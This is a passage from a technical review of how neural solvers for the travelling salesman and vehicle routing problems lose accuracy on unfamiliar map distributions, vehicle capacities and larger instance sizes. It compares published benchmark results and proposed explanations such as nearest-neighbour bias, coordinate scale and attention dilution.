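| CycleFormer, large | 0.15% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 32.8% |

For every solver except TSP-GNN, the drilling gap fell to about 2% or less. These networks could therefore represent a good rule for parallel rows, but had not learned it because their training maps did not require it. The new rule did not conflict with the old one, since the uniform gaps stayed the same or fell slightly, apart from a tiny rise for POMO. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training alone, because no comparison run added only uniform maps. In terms of the invented policies in the previous section, the networks could learn a policy C that did well on both kinds of map,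 but uniform training had not produced one.

The drilling result comes from the kind of map the solvers were fine-tuned on. The other two columns are more informative about whether fine-tuning removed a general reliance on nearest neighbours, and their results are mixed. TSP-Transformer's convolution gap fell by 86%, but CycleFormer's fell only from 72.8% to 66.8%, and POMO's hardly changed. On scale-free maps, most improvements were small and POMO got slightly worse.

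### Is the nearest neighbour to blame?

None of the solvers simply follows the nearest-neighbour heuristic. In *Solve routing problems with a residual edge-graph attention neural network* (2021), always moving to the nearest unvisited city gave a gap of 22.9% on uniform maps with 50 cities. TSP-Transformer's gap was about a ninetieth of that. To do this well on uniform maps, a solver must usually reject the nearest city when choosing it would be a serious mistake. The claim that solvers lean on nearest neighbours can therefore only mean that they have learned the exceptions that occur on uniform maps and fall back on nearness elsewhere.

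The parallel rows fit this weaker claim, but some of the gaps are too large for it to explain. On two clean rows, zigzagging always produces a tour less than 50% longer than the optimum, however long the rows are and however far apart. (If the rows are further apart than neighbouring points within a row, the nearest neighbour lies along the row and the heuristic does well.) CycleFormer's gaps of 70% and 93% exceed this limit. The real drilling instances contain noise, so the limit does not apply to them exactly, and running the nearest-neighbour heuristic on the same maps would have been a useful check. But CycleFormer's tours probably went wrong in other ways too.

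Li and Zhang also ran TSP-Transformer on 10,000 uniform maps of 50 cities and counted a tour as defective if its gap was above 0.1%. Defective tours were generally more common on low-density maps. I find this more convincing evidence about density than the drilling results, because the generator, number of cities and map scale stayed the same.

 Low-density maps may also be harder for any fast method, however, and a correlation cannot separate that from a bias towards near cities.

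Across distributions, density predicts the losses poorly. Every solver except POMO did worse on the convolution maps than on the scale-free maps, and TSP-Transformer's gap was ten times as large. If low density were the main problem, the opposite should have happened, because the scale-free maps have an average density of 0.757 and the convolution maps have 0.864, almost the same as uniform maps. Li and Zhang cite the slight drop from 0.874 to 0.864 as support for their measure, but it is hard to see how a difference of one city in a hundred could raise a gap from 0.25% to 30.7%.

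Scale is another possible explanation. The optimal tour averages 5.69 in length on the uniform maps and 4.71 on the scale-free maps, but only 1.97 on the drilling maps and 1.92 on the convolution maps. The points in the drilling and convolution maps must lie much closer together or fill much less of the square. The networks take raw coordinates as input, so a map at a third of the usual scale is unlike their training data even if its shape is ordinary. The nearest-neighbour heuristic, by contrast, gives the same tour at any scale.

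The fine-tuning results also fit an explanation based on scale or on how the points fill the square. Training on drilling maps helped TSP-Transformer and the larger CycleFormer much more on convolution maps than on scale-free maps. Convolution maps have tour lengths similar to those of drilling maps but ordinary density, while scale-free maps have low density but longer tours. If fine-tuning had mainly corrected a bias towards nearby cities, one would expect it to help more on the scale-free maps. Running the original solvers on uniform maps shrunk to a third of their size would test the effect of scale. Shrinking changes neither the density nor the optimal order of the cities, so any increase in the gap would be due to scale.

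### Evidence from inside the networks

Another approach is to examine the vectors that a solver computes. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, tested whether these vectors contain information about when the nearest city is the wrong choice. They generated random maps and looked for steps where the optimal tour and a greedy tour choose different next cities. At each such step, they paired the current city with the optimal next city and with the nearest one. They used an exact solver to confirm that forcing the link to the nearest city into the tour, or forbidding the link to the optimal one, made the tour longer.

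They then trained a probe, a simple linear model, to tell optimal pairs from greedy pairs using only the network's vectors. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random optimal pair above a random greedy pair, so 0.5 is chance. The probe scored at chance with the vectors from before the first attention layer, as did a probe given only the distance. With the final vectors for 20-city maps, plus products of the two cities' vectors as extra inputs, it reached 0.83 for AM and 0.86 for POMO and LEHD.

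AM and POMO, both trained by reinforcement learning, therefore encode more than which city is nearest. But a probe can find information that the solver never uses. These maps also came from the standard training distribution, so a solver could still handle the exceptions correctly on uniform maps and fail on them elsewhere.

For LEHD, Zhang and colleagues also changed the vectors. Two of the 128 numbers in each final vector had most of the probe's weight. Keeping only those two raised LEHD's gap on 100-city maps from 0.57% to 0.65%, while setting those two to zero raised it to 60.4%. LEHD's choices depend on these two numbers, but LEHD learned by imitation, and Zhang and colleagues found no such dominant numbers in AM or POMO.

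In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) searched for features without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a solver by reinforcement learning on uniform 100-city maps, then fitted a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the solver's internal vectors as a combination of a few learned features. Some features were active for cities on the outer boundary of the map, some for cities in dense regions, and some on either side of a dividing line. All of these describe a city's place in the wider map, but Narad and colleagues identified them by eye and did not test whether they affect the solver's choices.

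Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, did test for effects on choices. They took steps at which a solver gave its second choice a probability above 20%, and looked at the route it would follow after that choice. They then moved the later cities on this route closer together without moving the first-choice and second-choice cities. This makes the second choice more attractive to a solver that looks ahead. LEHD's preference shifted clearly towards the second choice, and POMO's shifted much less. POMO therefore seems fairly short-sighted, which is close to what Li and Zhang claim, although a short-sighted rule need not be a nearest-neighbour rule.

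Askari and colleagues also ran a control for nearest neighbours, but only on LEHD. On 100-city maps, a probe predicted LEHD's move two steps ahead with 86% accuracy. The probe was still 68% accurate at steps where LEHD's next move was not to the nearest unvisited city. The same control for POMO or AM would be more relevant here.

Askari and colleagues describe a different pattern in AM and POMO. AM tends to sweep anticlockwise around its starting city and POMO clockwise, and both repeatedly swing between the edge and the interior of the map. They argue that this pattern works when cities fill a square evenly but causes unnecessary jumps between clusters. The direction of the sweep does no harm, since a tour is the same length either way round. The researchers' measure also averages signed angles over many maps, so it would show no pattern for a solver that swept just as rigidly but in varying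 directions. The swings between edge and interior are better evidence of a fixed routine. When the researchers retrained POMO on clustered maps, it swung mostly within clusters, so the routine depends on the training distribution.

The rotation test by Askari and colleagues bears more directly on nearest neighbours. A rule based only on distances would give the same tour at every angle, but POMO's output depends on the map's orientation. They solved each map at six angles and recorded the difference between the largest and smallest gap. On uniform 100-city maps, this difference averaged 1.7 percentage points for POMO and 4.8 for AM. On clustered maps, it averaged 11.6 and 80.0 points. Some of these angles can push the corners of a map outside the unit square, and comparing the best and worst of six results exaggerates the typical effect. But much of the solvers' error on clustered maps still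 depends on where the cities lie in the coordinate system, which a preference for near cities cannot explain.

### A test that would isolate density

Isolating the effect of density would require maps that differ in density and almost nothing else. The two rows of points can provide them. If the points in each row are again 1 apart, the shortest tour goes round the rectangle whether the rows are 0.9 or 1.1 apart, with length 9.8 or 10.2 respectively. But at 0.9 each point's nearest neighbour is in the opposite row, and at 1.1 it is in the same row, so the density rises from 0.4 to 1. Starting from a corner, the nearest-neighbour heuristic produces a tour 29% longer than the shortest on the narrower rectangle and finds the shortest tour on the wider one.

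A solver that relies on nearest neighbours should likewise do much worse on the narrower rectangle. If it fails because the rows' shape or the map's scale is unfamiliar, it should do about equally badly on both rectangles. Counting how many cities are next to their nearest neighbour on the solver's tour would also help show whether a bad tour was bad because it was greedy. On the narrower rectangle, the optimal tour has four such cities and a full zigzag has all ten.

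## How much do solvers lose when the instances change but their size does not?

Li and Zhang designed their drilling maps to catch solvers that favour nearby cities, so the losses on them may be unusually large. Two newer benchmarks cover a wider range of changes. Both keep the number of cities or customers at 100, as in training, so a change in size cannot explain the losses.

### A benchmark with 179 settings

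Yi and colleagues built 54 test sets for the TSP, 64 for the CVRP, and 61 for the CVRP with time windows, where each customer accepts service only during a given interval. Each set contains 128 instances. The maps come in nine families:

| Family | Where the points lie |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Uniform, with one or more empty holes |
| Implosion | Uniform, except that 30% of the points crowd into dense spots |
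| Expansion | Uniform, then stretched, bent or sheared |
| Grid | On a 10 × 10 lattice with small random shifts |
| Gaussian | In a bell-shaped crowd around the centre |
| Beta | Crowded towards the edges, one corner or the centre |
| Annulus | In a ring |
| Stripe | In two or eight vertical bands |
| Cluster | In several separate or overlapping groups |

Each family has four to eight variants. The CVRP part also includes five demand distributions and five vehicle capacities on otherwise standard instances.

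Yi and colleagues ran existing solvers on these sets without further training. The next table gives average TSP gaps relative to LKH3 for uniform maps and five of the families. The first four solvers learned from uniform maps only. The two AMDKD solvers learned from several teacher networks, each trained on a different instance distribution.

| TSP solver | Uniform | Explosion | Grid | Beta | Stripe | Cluster |
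|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.88% | 0.77% | 1.28% | 1.86% | 2.99% | 3.89% |
| ELG | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.12% | 1.03% | 1.70% | 2.45% |
| INViT | 3.80% | 3.85% | 3.51% | 4.15% | 5.36% | 5.90% |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 0.50% | 0.94% | 5.71% | 5.03% | 1.62% |
| AMDKD-AM | 3.84% | 3.70% | 4.33% | 11.91% | 12.07% | 12.74% |
| AMDKD-POMO | 1.02% | 0.84% | 1.43% | 0.63% | 1.35% | 1.12% |

POMO's gap is more than four times as large on clustered maps as on uniform ones, but its tours get only about 3% longer relative to LKH3's. Its gap rises by less than one percentage point on seven of the nine families, and falls slightly on maps with holes. These losses are much smaller than the ten-point loss on drilling maps in the previous section.

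The hardest maps differ between solvers. POMO, ELG and INViT, which were trained by reinforcement learning on uniform maps, all do worst on clusters and second worst on stripes. LEHD, which was trained by imitation, handles clusters fairly well, but its gap on beta maps is about ten times its uniform gap, so imitation learning does not prevent these losses. The two training methods may produce different shortcuts, but the difference could also come from the architecture, since LEHD does most of its computation in the decoder and POMO does most of it in the encoder.

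### Why some gaps are negative

On the CVRP, several solvers beat the reference solver on uniform instances:

| CVRP solver | Uniform | Explosion | Cluster | Annulus | Stripe | Demand | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | −0.93% | −0.19% | 3.25% | 7.11% | 8.30% | 1.49% | 8.34% |
| ELG | −0.38% | 0.18% | 3.52% | 0.31% | 2.02% | 1.94% | 4.89% |
| INViT | 6.13% | 6.38% | 10.60% | 6.65% | 10.45% | 9.69% | 11.73% |
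| BQ | 0.02% | 0.80% | 2.90% | 1.00% | 3.02% | 2.92% | 5.18% |
| LEHD | 2.77% | 0.33% | 3.96% | 0.61% | 2.92% | 2.88% | 3.97% |
| AMDKD-POMO | −0.83% | −0.01% | 2.37% | 1.13% | 1.77% | 1.87% | 5.53% |

These gaps are negative because Yi and colleagues limited LKH3 to 100 trials (rounds of search), so it often stopped before finding the best solution. If LKH3 stops at routes totaling 102 km when the best total is 100 km, a learned solver that finds 101 km has a reported gap of about −1%, although its true gap is +1%.

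This complicates comparisons between distributions, because there is good evidence that LKH3 stops closer to the optimum on some instances than on others. On thin rings, one of the networks Yi and colleagues tested has a gap of −3.26%, so LKH3's solutions there must be at least 3.4% longer than necessary on average. They also tested the solver MatNet on a version of the CVRP where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Its gap was −1.49% on the training distribution and −3.92% when most customers placed large orders. LKH3 probably did worse on the large orders, because MatNet is unlikely to have improved on unfamiliar instances.

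A change of one or two points in the CVRP table is therefore hard to interpret. For example, in one of the five demand distributions, orders have the same average size as in training and vary less. POMO's gap still rises from −0.93% to 1.17%, while LEHD's falls slightly, from 2.77% to 2.61%. Larger changes are more reliable, especially when other solvers do well on the same instances.

### A few settings cause most of the damage

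POMO's average gap of 8.30% on stripes comes mostly from one of the eight variants, where the gap is 50.55%. The other seven average about 2.6%. Its average of 7.11% on annuli likewise comes mostly from thin rings, where the gap is 43.25%. The gap is 5.89% on rings with most customers on one side and slightly negative on the other four variants.

Across all 64 CVRP settings, POMO's median gap is 1.4%. The gap is above 10% in only five settings, two of which have a large vehicle capacity. The other three are the thin ring, the worst stripe variant, and maps with most customers packed into one corner (12.29%).

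The stripe results allow a closer look, because Yi and colleagues varied the width of the bands, their number, and how evenly they divided the customers. With two bands, POMO's gaps are:

| Two vertical bands | Customers split evenly | Customers split 25 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide (0.20) | 0.63% | 2.02% |
| Narrow (0.04) | 7.11% | 50.55% |

Narrow bands hurt POMO somewhat and an uneven split hurts it a little, but the two together make it fail badly. No other solver fails like this on the narrow, uneven bands. ELG's gap is 2.48%, BQ's is 4.93%, and AMDKD-POMO's is 1.95%. The instances therefore aren't especially hard, so POMO's problem must come from what it learned or how its network processes such maps.

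POMO also does worse on lopsided maps in other families. Its gap is 2.03% on eight equal clusters and 7.55% when one cluster usually holds most of the customers. On rings, the gap rises from −0.50% to 5.89% when the customers gather on one side. These results fit the argument that uniform training almost never produces lopsided maps, although the two sets of clustered maps also differ in the number and shape of their clusters. The thin ring is not lopsided, so lopsidedness cannot be the whole explanation.

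These failures also come from a single trained POMO network, and another training run might fail on different maps. Yi and colleagues trained their own solver four times with different random seeds and got similar results each time, but they did not do this for POMO. The published averages don't show whether POMO's routes on the narrow, uneven bands are all about 50% too long or some are much worse and others only slightly too long.

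### Changing only the vehicle's capacity

Changing the vehicle's capacity alters only one number, while changing the map alters many things at once, including distances, density and symmetry. In *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems with Different Constraint Tightness Degrees*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the capacity while using uniform maps and the standard demands of 1 to 9. They tested solvers trained at a capacity of 50 on seven capacities from 10 to 500, with 10,000 instances for each. Every solver used greedy decoding, and the reference was HGS.

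The last column in the table below is a simple baseline. Luo and colleagues followed a near-optimal TSP tour of each map in order, returning to the depot whenever the next customer's demand exceeded the vehicle's remaining capacity. I calculated the column's gaps from the average lengths they report for four of the capacities.

| Capacity | AM | POMO | ELG | INViT | BQ | LEHD | TSP tour cut into routes |
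|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.16% | 20.26% | 10.44% | 17.44% | 18.02% | 36.56% | 17.9% |
| 50 (training) | 7.66% | 3.66% | 5.24% | 7.85% | 3.25% | 4.22% | 15.2% |
| 100 | 12.85% | 11.17% | 10.91% | 11.12% | 3.48% | 4.87% | – |
| 200 | 21.63% | 22.45% | 18.70% | 14.36% | 4.53% | 4.18% | – |
| 300 | 26.26% | 29.56% | 22.81% | 15.86% | 6.53% | 5.78% | – |
| 400 | 25.35% | 30.80% | 21.84% | 12.61% | 6.54% | 4.92% | 9.2% |
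| 500 | 27.23% | 34.12% | 24.05% | 13.71% | 8.16% | 6.82% | 1.4% |

At the training capacity of 50, all six solvers easily beat the cut-up TSP tour. At a capacity of 500, they all lose to it, and at a capacity of 10, AM, POMO, BQ and LEHD do too, even though the tour orders customers without regard to demand. What these solvers learned about combining customers into routes at a capacity of 50 therefore makes their routes worse at some other capacities.

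Luo and colleagues conclude that existing solvers generally overfit, in the loose sense of the word, to the training capacity. This does not hold for LEHD, whose gap is slightly lower at a capacity of 200 than at 50. At high capacities, the four solvers in the table trained by reinforcement learning lose much more than BQ and LEHD, which were trained by imitation but also differ in architecture.

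### A solver trained on the wrong problem does better

At a capacity of 500, the CVRP is almost a TSP. The total demand also averages 500, so one vehicle can serve every customer in about half the instances, and the rest usually need only a short second route. The best CVRP solutions have an average length of 7.87, compared with 7.80 for a single tour of the same points.

Luo and colleagues measure the similarity of two problems A and B by adapting the best solution of each to the rules of the other:

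similarity = [1 − (L_B(A) − L_B) / L_B] × [1 − (L_A(B) − L_A) / L_A]

Here L_B is the best length for problem B, and L_B(A) is the length after adapting A's best solution to B. At a capacity of 500, adapting the TSP solution to the CVRP gives a length of 7.98, and adapting the CVRP solution to the TSP gives 7.83. The similarity is

(1 − 0.11/7.87) × (1 − 0.03/7.80) ≈ 0.986 × 0.996 ≈ 98.2%

At the training capacity of 50, it is only 53.5%.

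On the CVRP instances with a capacity of 500, a POMO network trained on the TSP had a gap of 2.5%, compared with 34.12% for the POMO network trained on the CVRP itself. The CVRP-trained network's routes were therefore about 31% longer than those of the TSP-trained network.

The 2.5% is also close to what one would expect. Kwon and colleagues measured a gap of 1.07% for a single greedy POMO tour on the TSP, and cutting an optimal TSP tour into CVRP routes adds another 1.4% at this capacity. Together these give a gap of about 2.5% (1.0107 × 1.014 ≈ 1.025). If Luo and colleagues converted the network's tours in the same way, the TSP-trained network did about as well here as on its own training distribution.

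This is the strongest evidence so far that the training distribution, rather than the difficulty of the instances, causes a large loss. The two networks have nearly the same architecture, and one of them finds good routes through the same points. However, the TSP network never sees the demands and never has to decide when to return to the depot, because the conversion handles that. The result therefore doesn't prove that one POMO network could do well at capacities of both 50 and 500. Training on varied capacities, covered in a later section, tests that better.

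The CVRP-trained network must adjust to the larger capacity to some extent, though the comparison doesn't identify the rule it follows. If it always sent each vehicle back to the depot after about ten customers, the usual number in training, its routes at a capacity of 500 would have an average length of about 15.55 at best. That is the best possible length at a capacity of 50, and it would leave a gap of 98%, whereas POMO's gap is 34%.

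POMO might still return to the depot too often, or it might visit the customers in a poor order because the demands are smaller than any in training. At a capacity of 500, the demands are between 0.002 and 0.018 of capacity, while the training minimum was 0.02. One could distinguish these explanations by deleting the unnecessary depot visits from POMO's solutions. If this removed most of the gap, the problem would be early returns, and otherwise it would be the order of the customers.

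Luo and colleagues ran a similar comparison at a capacity of 10, where a vehicle can serve only about two customers. They took a POMO network trained on the open vehicle routing problem, in which vehicles do not have to return to the depot, and tested it on the ordinary CVRP. Its gap was 1.9%, compared with 20.26% for the standard network. This again shows that the architecture can handle these instances. It does not show that training on a similar problem helped, because the first network had also trained at a capacity of 10 and the standard one had not.

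### Why two studies report different losses for POMO

For POMO under capacity changes, Yi and colleagues report an average gap of 8.34%, while the average from Luo and colleagues is 21.72%. The two studies agree much better than these figures suggest. They share two capacities, 50 and 200:

| POMO's gap | Capacity 50 | Capacity 200 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | −0.93% | 18.04% | 19.0 points |
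| Luo and colleagues | 3.66% | 22.45% | 18.8 points |

The gap rises by almost the same amount in both studies. Luo and colleagues report gaps about 4.5 points higher than Yi and colleagues at both capacities, as one would expect, because they use a stronger reference solver and decode a single greedy solution, whereas Yi and colleagues start POMO from each of the 100 customers and keep the best result.

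The range of capacities explains another part of the difference. Yi and colleagues tested 20, 80, 120, 200 and 250, which leaves out the extremes of 10 and 500. Interpolating Luo and colleagues' results to these five capacities lowers POMO's estimated average gap from 21.7% to about 17%. Subtracting the 4.5 points gives about 12.7%, close to the plain average of 11.4% for Yi and colleagues' five measured gaps.

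The rest comes from how the gaps were averaged. Yi and colleagues pooled all the instances of a family, which appears to give more weight to instances with long routes. Routes are longest when capacity is tight, and POMO's gap is only 3.88% at a capacity of 20, compared with 27.46% at 250. Pooling therefore lowers the average from 11.4% to 8.34%.

### Time windows

Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with time windows as with capacity. They trained POMO on one standard set of windows, then made every window narrower or wider. The gap was 11.39% with the original windows, 14.95% with windows a fifth as wide, and 33.56% with windows three times as wide. POMO therefore loses most when the constraint nearly disappears, since at three times the width the best routes are only about 2% longer than with no windows. The absolute gaps may be unusually high, though, because this network trained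 on only 10 million instances, a twentieth of the number in POMO's longest original training run.

The standard generator tends to give customers far from the depot later time windows, so a solver could learn to infer lateness from distance instead of using the windows themselves. To test for this shortcut, Yi and colleagues drew the start of each window independently of distance in one test set. LEHD-VCT+MEM, a version of LEHD that Luo and colleagues trained on varied constraints, had a gap of 18.52% on this set and 19.39% on the standard one, so it shows no sign of relying on the link between distance and time. But a solver with a gap of 19% on standard instances may have learned too little about time windows for this to be a good test.

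### Solvers that lose little

Some learned solvers still perform well when the instances change. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to read a description of an instance and write a solution. They first trained it to imitate conventional solvers on 500,000 instances per problem, then used reinforcement learning to reduce rule violations and improve the solutions. On the TSP, its gap was 1.07% when it generated eight solutions and kept the best. Jiang and colleagues report that it also generalises to routing instances from other distributions.

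This is weak evidence against the shortcut explanation, because the training data already covered a range of sizes and distributions. The description of each TSP instance also listed every city's two nearest neighbours and their distances, so the model did not have to compute these from unfamiliar coordinates. Unlike POMO, the model has no mask to guarantee a valid solution, and 9% of its TSP answers were invalid when it was given a single attempt.

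ELG is a better counterexample. It was trained by reinforcement learning on uniform maps only, yet in the benchmark by Yi and colleagues its TSP gap rises by less than half a percentage point on seven of the nine map families. Its largest average gap on any family is 2.45%, on clusters. Uniform training can therefore produce a solver that handles most of these maps well. ELG is much less robust to changes in vehicle capacity, with a gap of 24.05% at a capacity of 500.

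### Typical and worst losses

Each loss in the table below is the rise in a solver's gap, in percentage points, from its training distribution to the changed instances. "Typical" is the median loss across the changed settings. The TSP rows average over whole map families, which may hide individual failures like those on the CVRP.

| Change | Solver | Typical loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP maps | POMO | 0.4 | 3.0 (clusters) |
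| TSP maps | ELG | 0.4 | 1.8 (clusters) |
| TSP maps | LEHD | 0.2 | 5.1 (beta) |
| CVRP maps | POMO | 2.3 | 51.5 (narrow, uneven bands) |
| CVRP demands | POMO | 2.5 | 2.7 (mostly small orders) |
| CVRP capacity, 20 to 250 | POMO | 6.8 | 28.4 (capacity 250) |
| CVRP capacity, 10 to 500 | POMO | 22.3 | 30.5 (capacity 500) |
| CVRP capacity, 10 to 500 | BQ | 3.3 | 14.8 (capacity 10) |
| CVRP capacity, 10 to 500 | LEHD | 1.1 | 32.3 (capacity 10) |
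| Width of time windows | POMO | 7.6 | 22.2 (three times as wide) |

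## How much do solvers lose on instances larger than those in training?

On TSP instances with 100 cities, changing how the cities are distributed usually raises POMO's optimality gap by less than one percentage point. Adding cities raises it far more, even if they stay uniformly distributed. *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 40.6% for POMO on uniform maps of 1,000 cities, well above the nearest-neighbour heuristic's gap of roughly 25% at 100 cities.

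Training on larger maps takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning on 12.8 million maps of 200 cities. Even after 500 hours on university hardware, it struggled to beat farthest insertion, which repeatedly adds the city farthest from the current tour. An identical network trained on maps of 20 to 50 cities did better on 200-city maps. Chen and colleagues add that imitation learning lacks good solutions to copy for large maps, while reinforcement learning gets only one score for a very long series of choices. Most researchers therefore train on about 100 cities and rely on the learned rule to work on larger maps.

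### From 50 cities to 200

Joshi and colleagues ran the first controlled study of whether solvers trained on small instances work on larger ones. They changed one part of a small network at a time and tested each version on 1,280 maps at each size from 10 to 200 cities, in steps of 10. Most of their networks learned by imitation, so the comparisons are better evidence about network design than about reinforcement learning.

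They first trained five identical networks, four on a fixed size (20, 50, 100 or 200 cities) and one on a mixture of sizes from 20 to 50. The mixed network did well throughout its training range, but beyond 50 cities it did no better than the network trained only on 50. The 100-city network was the only one to beat farthest insertion at 200 cities, but it did poorly on very small maps.

A solver trained on 100 cities has trouble with 20, even though smaller instances are easier, so its rule must depend on the training size in some way. Failure at 200 cities is weaker evidence of this because the problem might simply be too hard for the solver.

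By contrast, the reinforcement learning networks that kept improving as they trained on more maps of 20 to 50 cities also improved on maps of 100 cities, so at least part of what they learned was useful at both sizes. If training had mainly refined a rule that works only on small maps, the results at 100 cities would probably have stalled or gotten worse.

Constructive solvers, which build a tour one city at a time, generalized to larger maps much better than networks that score all possible links at once. Networks trained by reinforcement learning gained less from search than those trained by imitation, and they assigned very high probability to their choices even at sizes not used in training.

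Later solvers raised the limit from 200 cities to about 1,000. BQ and LEHD process the remaining cities again at each step instead of encoding the map once. Other researchers cut large maps into pieces of the training size, or used a network to guide a conventional solver. Joshi and colleagues report that one such hybrid, NeuroLKH, works well on maps of 5,000 cities. But the conventional algorithm in a hybrid works at any size, so the hybrid's success is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

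### From 1,000 cities to 100,000

Chen and colleagues tested several solvers on much larger uniform maps. The table shows gaps relative to LKH3. POMO and ELG solved eight flipped and rotated copies of each map, while the other learned solvers decoded greedily. A dash means the solver ran out of memory. For comparison, the table includes random insertion, which adds cities in random order, each where it lengthens the tour least.

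| Solver | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 12.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| POMO | 40.6% | 72.1% | – | – | – |
| ELG | 11.3% | 18.1% | – | – | – |
| BQ | 2.3% | 14.3% | 25.0% | – | – |
| LEHD | 3.1% | 15.5% | 27.2% | – | – |
| INViT | 6.7% | 6.9% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

Random insertion's percentage gap hardly grows with size. A longer tour gives a solver more chances to make mistakes, but each mistake adds a smaller percentage to the tour's length, so a rule that works equally well everywhere should have a roughly constant percentage gap. The gaps for POMO, BQ and LEHD rise steeply, which shows that their rules get worse on larger maps. By 10,000 cities, BQ and LEHD both have larger gaps than random insertion.

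The problem extends beyond a few older solvers. In their 2026 survey, Ba and colleagues benchmarked representative solvers without further training and found that many did worse than random insertion or even the nearest-neighbour heuristic. They conclude that the usual tests overstate how well solvers perform.

INViT is the exception. Its gap rises by only half a point as the maps grow from 1,000 to 100,000 cities, so a solver can be trained by reinforcement learning on small maps without its gap rising steeply. Unlike the other solvers, INViT looks only at the area around the current city and enlarges this area to a standard size.

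On the CVRP, POMO's gap was 145% at 1,000 customers and 402% at 5,000. But Chen and colleagues also raised the vehicle capacity, to 200 and 300, so these figures don't measure the effect of size alone. When Luo and colleagues used the same capacities with only 100 customers, POMO's gaps were 22% and 30%, which suggests that size caused most of the loss.

LEHD adds more unnecessary distance on the CVRP with 10,000 customers than on the TSP (29.0 units compared with 19.6), although its percentage gap is less than half as large, at 12.8%. The percentage is misleadingly small because the best CVRP routes are over three times as long as the TSP tour, largely due to trips to and from the depot.

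### Making a large map look small

INViT's enlargement step also works on solvers that trained without it. Chen and colleagues call this test-time projection. At each step, they take the 100 unvisited cities nearest to the current one and transform their coordinates:

x′ = (x − x_min) / r and y′ = (y − y_min) / r

Here x_min and y_min are the smallest coordinates in the neighbourhood, and r is the larger of its width and height. The neighbourhood now spans the unit square, as a training map does, and the network chooses the next city from it.

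On a uniform map of 10,000 cities, a city's 100 nearest neighbours lie within about 0.056 of it, so the neighbourhood is about 0.11 wide. Projection enlarges it roughly nine times, which raises the average distance between nearest neighbours from 0.005 to about 0.044, close to the 0.05 of a 100-city training map. At 100,000 cities, projection enlarges the neighbourhood about 28 times.

Shifting and enlarging a map doesn't change which route through it is shortest. The projection distorts only the position of the city where the tour began and must end. That city usually lies outside the neighbourhood, and the projection moves it to the edge of the square. The network still receives its approximate direction, but not its distance.

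For LEHD, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the coordinates separately. The two versions in the middle of the next table use the same network and choose from the same number of neighbours, but only one enlarges the neighbourhood. The POMO gaps come from dividing the tour lengths Chen and colleagues report by LKH3's. They are approximate because the test maps may differ, but optimal tours on uniform maps this large vary little in length.

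| Solver and input | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEHD, whole map | 3.1% | 15.5% | 27.2% | – | – |
| LEHD, 100 neighbours | 4.5% | 12.8% | 17.4% | 48.0% | 121.4% |
| LEHD, 100 neighbours, enlarged | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| POMO, 100 neighbours | 44% | 89% | 114% | 145% | 165% |
| POMO, 100 neighbours, enlarged, several views | 29% | 33% | 32% | 33% | 31% |

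At 100,000 cities, LEHD's tours are more than twice as long as LKH3's, but only 3.2% longer when the coordinates are enlarged to the scale used in training. The enlargement doesn't change the network's weights, so LEHD had already learned a rule that works on instances with a thousand times as many cities as those in training, but only when the coordinates are on the training scale.

POMO's result is harder to interpret because its enlarged version also combines the scores from several flipped or rotated views of the neighbourhood. Even so, its gap stops growing with size but stays at around 30%, compared with about 1% on 100-city maps. Something other than scale must cause most of the remaining gap.

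One likely cause is that a tour leaves holes and strips among the unvisited cities as it progresses, so even on a uniform map, a neighbourhood is often far from uniform. POMO did badly on some narrow and lopsided maps even at 100 customers, and the same weakness may partly explain its failure on large maps. LEHD probably copes better because it was trained on partly finished maps, while POMO's encoder received only complete ones.

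Chen and colleagues also had a language model write and revise the projection code over 105 generations, keeping the versions that gave the shortest tours. The resulting code lowered LEHD's gap by at most 0.3 points compared with INViT's hand-written method. The largest gain came at 1,000 cities, from code that essentially does the same enlargement as INViT's and rotates the neighbourhood by 180 degrees, so any real gain must come from LEHD's sensitivity to orientation.

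Extra search does not make up for leaving out the projection. After rebuilding parts of its tour 1,000 times, LEHD still had a gap of 12.5% at 10,000 cities. With projection and several views added, the same amount of rebuilding left a gap of 1.1% at 10,000 cities and 1.6% at 100,000.

Projection can also make routes longer. On three kinds of non-uniform CVRP map with 1,000 customers, LEHD's routes were 19% to 32% longer with the hand-written version than with no projection. This is probably because the depot often lies outside the neighbourhood, and moving it to the edge hides how far away it is. The language model's versions for the CVRP, which measure positions from the depot, avoided this loss. At 100,000 customers, the scale problem was so severe that even the hand-written projection shortened the routes by 32% to 57%.

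### What goes wrong inside the network

The projection results bear most directly on the idea that solvers fail because distances shrink. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.0016 at 100,000 cities, about a thirtieth of its value at 100 cities. The projection reverses this by enlarging the neighbourhood, and LEHD's performance recovers. This is nearly the opposite of shrinking a 50-city map, the test suggested earlier for the solvers that Li and Zhang studied. But the projection also shifts the neighbourhood, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of position.

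Another proposed mechanism is that attention spreads over too many cities. An attention layer gives each city a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Suppose one relevant city has a score 5 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

If one city scores 5 points higher than each of the others, a softmax gives it 60% of the weight at 100 cities, 13% at 1,000 and 1.5% at 10,000. A network trained on 100 cities only has to learn a lead large enough for that size, and the same lead may be too small on a larger map. To keep the weight at 60%, the lead would have to grow by about 2.3 points with each tenfold increase in cities.

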